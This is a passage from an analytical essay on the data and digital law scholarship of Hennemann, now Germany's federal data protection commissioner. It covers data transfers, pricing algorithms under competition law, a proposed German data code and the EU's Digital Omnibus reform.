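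Hennemann's CERRE chapter covers the wider question of how countries could regulate non-personal data so that more of it flows. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Huawei, Meta, Qualcomm and Vodafone supported the project. Their representatives commented on drafts, though CERRE states that the researchers worked with full academic independence. Hennemann sorts the options into six levels:

| Level | What the law does | Example |
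|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves data to general law | No special statute |
| 2 | Offers model terms or default rules for contracts | Principles by the American and European Law Institutes |
| 3 | Regulates particular actors or imposes mandatory contract rules | Data intermediation services under the DGA |
| 4 | Attributes data to someone | The user's data licence under the Data Act |
| 5 | Compels access | The user's right to readings from a connected product |
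| 6 | Sets rules on location, transfer and foreign access | Data localisation |

The EU works on most of these levels at once. For an international model, Hennemann recommends a lighter mix that relies mainly on contract law, with non-binding standard terms as the minimum. He rejects property rights in data and makes compulsory access optional, although it is the centrepiece of the Data Act. Several unnamed stakeholders in the chapter complain about regulatory burdens, and Hennemann shares some of that concern. But he also recommends protecting small firms and consumers from unfair terms, so the chapter doesn't simply reflect the sponsors' interests.

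He considers an international agreement on non-personal data a realistic long-term goal because such data seems less "culturally determined" than privacy. In the meantime, countries could adopt model laws. If enough did, others might follow to spare their firms a second set of rules. He also proposes a forum for exchanging ideas, perhaps a "Data 20" alongside the G20.

This optimism is in tension with another essay he published in the same month, which points out that geographical data can serve both navigation services and armies. Countries may have fewer cultural disagreements about machine data than about privacy, but they have strong strategic reasons to withhold it. An agreement on standard contract terms therefore seems much more likely than one on free transfer.

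### Data realpolitik

In the essay *Datenrealpolitik* (2022), Hennemann develops an idea from a newspaper article he wrote with Specht-Riemenschneider. Data realpolitik is a data policy that starts from technical and social facts. One is that data constantly crosses borders, often because people want it to. Another is that data now affects industrial, environmental, foreign and defence policy together. Governments therefore have to decide where to cooperate with other countries, where to compete, and where to do both.

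Hennemann insists that politicians openly state the trade-offs in their choices, since nobody can have maximum privacy, innovation, access and security at once. Anyone who wants more research data has to ask whether consent to narrowly defined purposes can provide it, and anyone who raises compliance costs should expect large companies to benefit. A government that forbids medical or climate researchers to exchange data with universities in authoritarian states has to explain what knowledge it is giving up. Individuals' free choices have downsides too, since people who upload videos to an app from an authoritarian state may be helping to train autonomous weapons.

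He applies the same reasoning to the GDPR's transfer rules. He warns that if the EU sets requirements that even liberal states under the rule of law can hardly meet, its law will lose appeal over time and other models will emerge. In 2020 he had worried that the EU would use its strong position too aggressively, and two years later he also worried that it might lose that position.

The essay names no country that turned away from the GDPR because of the transfer rules. The shift by African countries towards data localisation shows that alternatives are emerging, but it hardly confirms his explanation, since those countries are adding their own restrictions.

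Hennemann's remedy is data diplomacy. He welcomes the G7's principle of "data free flow with trust", under which countries try to make their different data protection systems work together. He also points to the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which the United States, Japan, Canada and other members of the Asia-Pacific trade group APEC founded in 2022. The forum's system certifies companies rather than assessing whole countries, as the EU does in its adequacy decisions. He thinks closer ties with trusted partners could also involve adjusting the EU's own standards in the medium term.

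He also raises the possibility of reversing the logic of adequacy decisions with a negative list of countries to which the EU would cut off data flows under certain conditions. A similar US Justice Department rule has since taken effect, in April 2025. It prohibits or restricts bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to six countries, including China and Russia. Hennemann returned to barriers of this general kind in "Stoppschilder für globale Datenströme?" ("Stop signs for global data flows?"), a June 2025 article with Alexander Wehde.

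### Fundamental rights and transfers to the United States

Defenders of strict transfer rules reply that data protection is a fundamental right, not just one policy goal among many. The European Commission's *Austausch und Schutz personenbezogener Daten in einer globalisierten Welt* (2017) bases this right on Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. If a company could avoid the GDPR by moving data to a server abroad, the right would be worth little. On this view, a country whose extensive surveillance makes transfers difficult has a reason to change its law.

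The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights limits what data realpolitik can achieve. The EU's Court of Justice requires protection abroad to be "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU, and bases that standard partly on the Charter. Legislators can simplify procedures, but they can't lower the standard for a friendly state by amending the GDPR. A negative list would face the same problem if it allowed free transfers to every country not on it. Hennemann is right that strict rules have drawbacks, but he says little about which of those rules the Charter leaves open to negotiation.

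In 2015 the Court annulled the decision behind Safe Harbour, an arrangement with the United States, and in 2020 it annulled the decision behind its successor, Privacy Shield. It did so both times because American intelligence agencies could access Europeans' data and Europeans lacked effective legal remedies.

The current arrangement is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, for which the Commission adopted an adequacy decision in July 2023. It lets data move freely to American companies that certify compliance with its principles. Transfers to other American companies still need safeguards such as standard contractual clauses. The United States also limited intelligence access to what is necessary and proportionate, and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints.

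Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the decision. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. The General Court had assessed the situation as it stood in 2023, before President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. The board reviews parts of the American safeguards, and the removals left it without a quorum.

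The political conditions Hennemann assumed in 2022 have also changed. Russia's war against Ukraine was then bringing liberal states closer together, and he hoped this would help data diplomacy. By April 2025, Voelsen's *Technologiepolitik unter Trump II* described American technology policy as a danger to Europe's economy and democracy, and as explicitly directed against European digital policy. Hennemann's distinction between trusted partners and countries on a negative list is much harder to apply when the largest partner no longer fits clearly into either group. As federal commissioner, Hennemann now represents Germany on the European Data Protection Board, which advises the Commission on adequacy decisions.

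## Artificial intelligence and the reform of EU digital law

Hennemann has written much less about AI than about data. The University of Freiburg's list of his publications up to January 2026 has eight entries with artificial intelligence or robo-advice in the title, and three of them are versions of one essay on competition law. None of the eight is about the AI Act, so any comment he made on it would be in a broader work such as his 2025 textbook. He has approached AI through the older fields of competition, data protection and trade law.

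### Pricing algorithms

The competition essay came out in German in 2018 and in English in 2020 as "Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law". In 2018 Hennemann and Boris Paal also wrote a 101-page study of data and competition law for a research project on big data.

The best-known problem in this field is pricing software. Suppose two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road each use a program that checks the other's price every few minutes. If one station cuts its price, the other matches it before many drivers notice, so the cut attracts few extra customers. Over time both programs learn that price cuts are unprofitable, and the two prices settle above the normal competitive level.

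EU law prohibits agreements between competitors and "concerted practices", in which they knowingly coordinate instead of competing. But a firm may watch its rival's prices and react to them. Whether the stations have broken the law therefore depends on how their prices came to match:

- If the owners agree on a price and let the software enforce it, they have formed a cartel in the ordinary way.
- If both owners leave pricing to the same supplier, the supplier can coordinate them. In *Eturas* (2016), a case about travel agencies that shared a booking system, the EU's Court of Justice held that courts may presume an agency took part in a cap on discounts if it knew of the cap and did not distance itself.
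- If each program learns separately that price cuts don't pay, nobody has agreed to anything, and the prohibition probably doesn't apply.

When the German essay appeared, there was little evidence that independent programs would behave like this. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let self-learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. When a rival cut its price, they cut theirs too, then gradually returned to the high price. Stephanie Assad and colleagues later studied German petrol stations. In places with two competing stations, margins rose only when both had apparently adopted pricing software. The researchers inferred from pricing patterns which stations used it, so the evidence is strong but indirect.

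Authorities have made more progress against software that competitors share. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, and in November 2025 it proposed a settlement that limits the use of rivals' confidential data. Germany has also partly closed the legal gap for programs that learn independently. Since November 2023 its competition authority has been able to order remedies after investigating a sector, even if no firm has broken the law.

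### Automated decisions and trade agreements

Robo-advisers are online services that ask customers about their savings and appetite for risk, then use algorithms to recommend or manage investments. Hennemann and Lea Katharina Kumkar wrote the chapter on automated decisions in a 2020 handbook on these services. The main rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the customer's explicit consent. Where the firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the customer contest the decision and have a person review it.

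How Article 22 applies to robo-advice depends on what the software does. If it recommends a fund and the customer clicks to buy, the customer has decided. If an insurer's software rejects an application and no employee looks at it, the insurer must rely on one of the exceptions. The Court of Justice extended the rule in a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, holding that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score. A firm therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to somebody else.

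Some of the African laws Hennemann compared in his chapter on AI, such as those of South Africa and Kenya, also restrict fully automated decisions. These rules protect individual applicants but do little for the communities that his idea of group privacy is meant to cover.

In 2025 he wrote two chapters covering AI for an Oxford volume on international economic law, one on multilateral rules for digital trade. Trade agreements affect AI mainly through clauses on data flows and software. For example, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids governments to demand a program's source code or algorithms as a condition of selling it in their territory, though regulators may still demand them for a specific investigation. Such a clause protects trade secrets but may make it harder to inspect AI systems routinely before they reach the market.

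### A code for German data law

Hennemann returned to his idea of a national data code in December 2024 in "Ein Datengesetzbuch für alles" ("One data code for everything"), an article for the policy newsletter *Tagesspiegel Background*. In spring 2025, the CDU, CSU and SPD included plans for a code in their coalition agreement. On 15 April, Hennemann and Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, published initial thoughts on such a code. The German research network DFN (2025) summarised them in its legal newsletter.

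They distinguish two options. Legislators could simply collect existing and future German statutes in one book, or they could reorganise the whole field systematically, which is more ambitious. Their outline has five parts:

- a general part with definitions, data formats, measures to improve data literacy, and rules on which country's law applies
- private law, above all data contracts
- duties to give access to data, open data, data localisation and foreign trade in data
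- rules for particular sectors, such as health, mobility, research and geographical data
- enforcement, both by authorities and by private parties in civil courts

They would therefore merge a good deal but also add new law. DFN lists incentives for data altruism, rules on standard terms in consumers' data contracts, and access to data for defence and civil protection. These additions would fill gaps that Hennemann had criticised in the DGA and the Data Act. None of the five parts is specifically about data protection, although his definition of data law includes it.

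The code would be weakest where EU law already applies. An EU regulation largely determines which country's law governs a contract, so a German code could not do much for the German farmer who buys an American harvester. Hennemann told the Bundestag in November 2024 that a national statute could change the DGA's basic conditions only to a limited extent. The code could do more in areas such as civil protection, where national legislators have more freedom.

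Wendehorst has also drafted a separate EU regulation on AI and data protection. According to the University of Vienna's *German Coalition Agreement* (2025), the regulation would largely exempt small and medium-sized firms, non-commercial activities and low-risk processing from the GDPR. The coalition agreement contains a similar demand. Wendehorst worked with Hennemann on the code, but the draft regulation is her own proposal.

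### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. As the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explained, it contains one regulation that amends only the AI Act and another that covers data law. The second would make the Data Act the EU's central statute for the data economy. It would repeal the DGA, the Open Data Directive and the regulation on the free flow of non-personal data, and move many of their rules into the Data Act.

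| Law | Main changes the Commission proposed |
|---|---|
| Data Act | Let data holders refuse to release trade secrets that are at high risk of leaking to countries with weaker protection; limit compulsory access by the state to public emergencies |
| DGA | Move its rules into the Data Act; make registration voluntary for data intermediation services |
| GDPR | Treat information as personal only for organisations that can realistically identify the person; confirm that legitimate interests can justify training AI; allow automated decisions under a contract even if a human could have taken them |
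| AI Act | Postpone the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the system; extend concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones |

The proposals address some of Hennemann's earlier criticisms. Voluntary registration would lighten the duties of data intermediation services, but it would not give them the incentives he had found lacking. The proposal on state access to data would remove the second case of "exceptional need", under which a statistics office can demand non-personal data outside an emergency.

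The new definition of personal data would have the widest effects. If the harvester's log identifies the driver just by a number that only the manufacturer can match to a name, the log would remain personal data for the manufacturer, but not for a repair firm with no realistic way of finding out the name. The repair firm could therefore use the log without following the GDPR. The new definition would remove some of the uncertainty that makes manufacturers reluctant to share mixed data, but the driver would have no right to ask the repair firm what it holds.

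The EU was still negotiating the package on 6 October 2026, according to Dachwitz's *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen*. He referred to the package as a whole, so the separate AI regulation may already have passed. That regulation was the more urgent of the two because of the August 2026 date.

### Simplification or deregulation

Hennemann supported the reform from the first day. In an article published on the website of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) on 19 November 2025, he and the law professor Jürgen Kühling called it urgently necessary to slim down EU law. An updated version appeared in the newspaper on 8 December. Dachwitz reported in *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt* that the article welcomed the Digital Omnibus. Hennemann, Yannick Gebehenne and Jan Siebler then analysed the package's proposals for simplifying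 data law in an article for the 2026 volume of EuDIR, a journal on European data law.

Hennemann's support for the general direction of reform is clearer than his view of individual amendments. At his first press conference as commissioner, he expressed "great understanding" for reforming the GDPR after ten years and said it should become easier to understand and apply. He also welcomed the debates on the omnibus and on a German data code. His most specific wish was to end the legal uncertainty about training AI.

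This uncertainty arises because developers collect huge amounts of text and images that contain personal data, and they can't ask everyone concerned for consent. They usually rely on their legitimate interests instead. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public posts, but this was a decision in urgent proceedings, and other courts may disagree. An explicit rule in the GDPR would make this legal basis easier to defend, though developers would still have to weigh the interests in each case.

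Hennemann wants limits on AI. The headline of dpa-AFX's *Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2026) summarises his position as AI also needing stop signs. At the press conference, he said that the balance in data protection law means some processing is not allowed.

The strongest opposition to the omnibus comes from those who regard it as deregulation. Six days before the Commission presented it, Dachwitz (2025), in *EU*, reported that 120 organisations had rejected the leaked draft on this ground. Agence Europe's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission’s plan* reports that the Social Democrats in the Parliament attacked the plans in an open letter, and that the Greens, the liberal Renew group and The Left also took positions. Data protection authorities have criticised the package too. The definition of personal data determines whether people have any rights under the GDPR at all, so the authorities'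 objection is hard to dismiss as a defence of paperwork.

Others think the package does not go far enough. In *Reform der Regulierung für Wettbewerbsfähigkeit und digitale Souveränität*, Koch and Weck (2026) call on the EU to fundamentally rework or repeal the AI Act. They argue that it adds to existing rules on product safety and liability, yet leaves developers unsure which data they may use for training. They would also focus the GDPR on the relationship between the state and citizens, and protect consumers through contract law. Roland Koch is a former premier of Hesse. He and Weck work at a Frankfurt research centre that, they disclose, receives funding from companies involved in official proceedings on these subjects.

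Even so, Koch and Weck reject the new definition of personal data. They argue that a test based on who holds the data is unsuitable for protecting fundamental rights and would make proof in court very difficult. They also find the proposed rules on AI training inadequate, both for developers and for the people the data describes.

They are further from Hennemann on the DGA. They call its rules on data intermediation and data altruism a failure and want the EU to delete them instead of moving them into the Data Act. Hennemann would rather add incentives. The low registration figures fit either view, since the EU has never tried the rules with the incentives he suggests.

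Braun, Grützmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Challenges of EU Digital Legislation and Targeted Simplification*, give a diagnosis close to Hennemann's picture of badly fitting layers. They welcome the Commission's intention but argue that deregulation will not solve the problem, because much of the difficulty comes from how the laws interact. For example, a public body that uses a high-risk AI system may have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights under the AI Act and on data protection under the GDPR. They suggest that where the duties have the same purpose, compliance with one law could count towards the other, which would reduce the work without changing the level of protection.

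This offers a way to judge the omnibus item by item. Merging four data laws into one is simplification if the duties remain in force. Narrowing the definition of personal data changes who has to comply with the GDPR, so it is better described as deregulation, whatever its merits. Hennemann's long-standing complaints about overlapping laws support the merger much more clearly than the narrower definition.

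He is also open to reforming supervision. In Germany, the federal states' authorities currently oversee most private companies' data protection. The federal government wants to transfer this task to the commissioner. Hennemann calls the plan "expedient", provided his office receives the necessary extra resources. A single authority could end differences in interpretation between the states. The states and their data protection authorities oppose the transfer and would rather improve the existing federal system.

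### The digital law society

Hennemann's most general essay on the digital order is "Digitalrechtsgesellschaft" ("Digital law society"), published in the law journal JZ in 2026. He gave his inaugural lecture in Freiburg under the same title on 4 July 2025, and the University of Freiburg published a recording. He also lectured on the subject in Mainz in January 2026. According to the announcement in Johannes Gutenberg-Universität Mainz's *Mainzer Vorträge zum Sicherheits- und Informationsrecht*, the term both describes digital societies and sets out a programme for them.

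Hennemann sees a market economy as the foundation of this society, in keeping with his preference for getting data by contract. But he holds that economic and non-economic ways of thinking coexist in digital spaces, causing friction that regulators have to deal with. A video platform, for example, sells advertising but is also a place where people argue about politics. A recommendation system that maximises viewing time may benefit the business and damage the debate. Competition law can help if one platform dominates the market, but it can't be used to decide what a fair debate requires.

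Territorial borders are also becoming more important in the digital world, which many people once imagined as borderless. The announcement links this "re-territorialisation" to geopolitical realities. Examples include data localisation and the US rule on bulk transfers of sensitive data. In February 2026, Hennemann's institute co-hosted a conference in Bonn on controlling the import and export of data.

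He presents the digital law society as an answer to growing authoritarian currents worldwide. The announcement describes these currents as following logics outside the state, competition, the human and even the Earth. These terms plausibly refer to powerful technology companies and their owners, who may want to escape regulation, avoid competition, overcome human limits or settle in space. On that reading, he is responding to private power as well as authoritarian governments.

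Law alone is a weak answer to authoritarianism, because authoritarian states regulate too. China has had comprehensive laws on data security and personal information since 2021, and they also serve state control. Besides digital law and markets, a digital law society therefore needs independent courts and rights that people can enforce against the government. Hennemann's objections to the intelligence reform suggest that he takes these safeguards seriously.

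These ideas overlap with digital sovereignty, which usually means a state or society's ability to make its own decisions about digital technology without depending too heavily on foreign suppliers. The term appears in neither the titles on his publication list nor the Mainz announcement. He adopted it publicly as commissioner, when he made digital sovereignty one of his priorities, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesdatenschutzbeauftragter Hennemann stellt sich vor* (2026).

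Koch and Weck define digital sovereignty as a state's interest in depending less on foreign-controlled critical infrastructure, and warn against confusing it with companies' competitiveness. The distinction is relevant to the omnibus because lighter rules may help European firms compete, but they also apply to the American companies on whose cloud services Europe depends. According to MLex's *EU digital law revisions risk eroding tech sovereignty, Green lawmakers say*, Green lawmakers object that the package puts deregulation before strategic autonomy. Hennemann supports both simpler rules and greater sovereignty. For cloud services, the two goals are easiest to combine in the Data Act's rules on switching providers, which reduce dependence on any one company without requiring customers to choose a European one.
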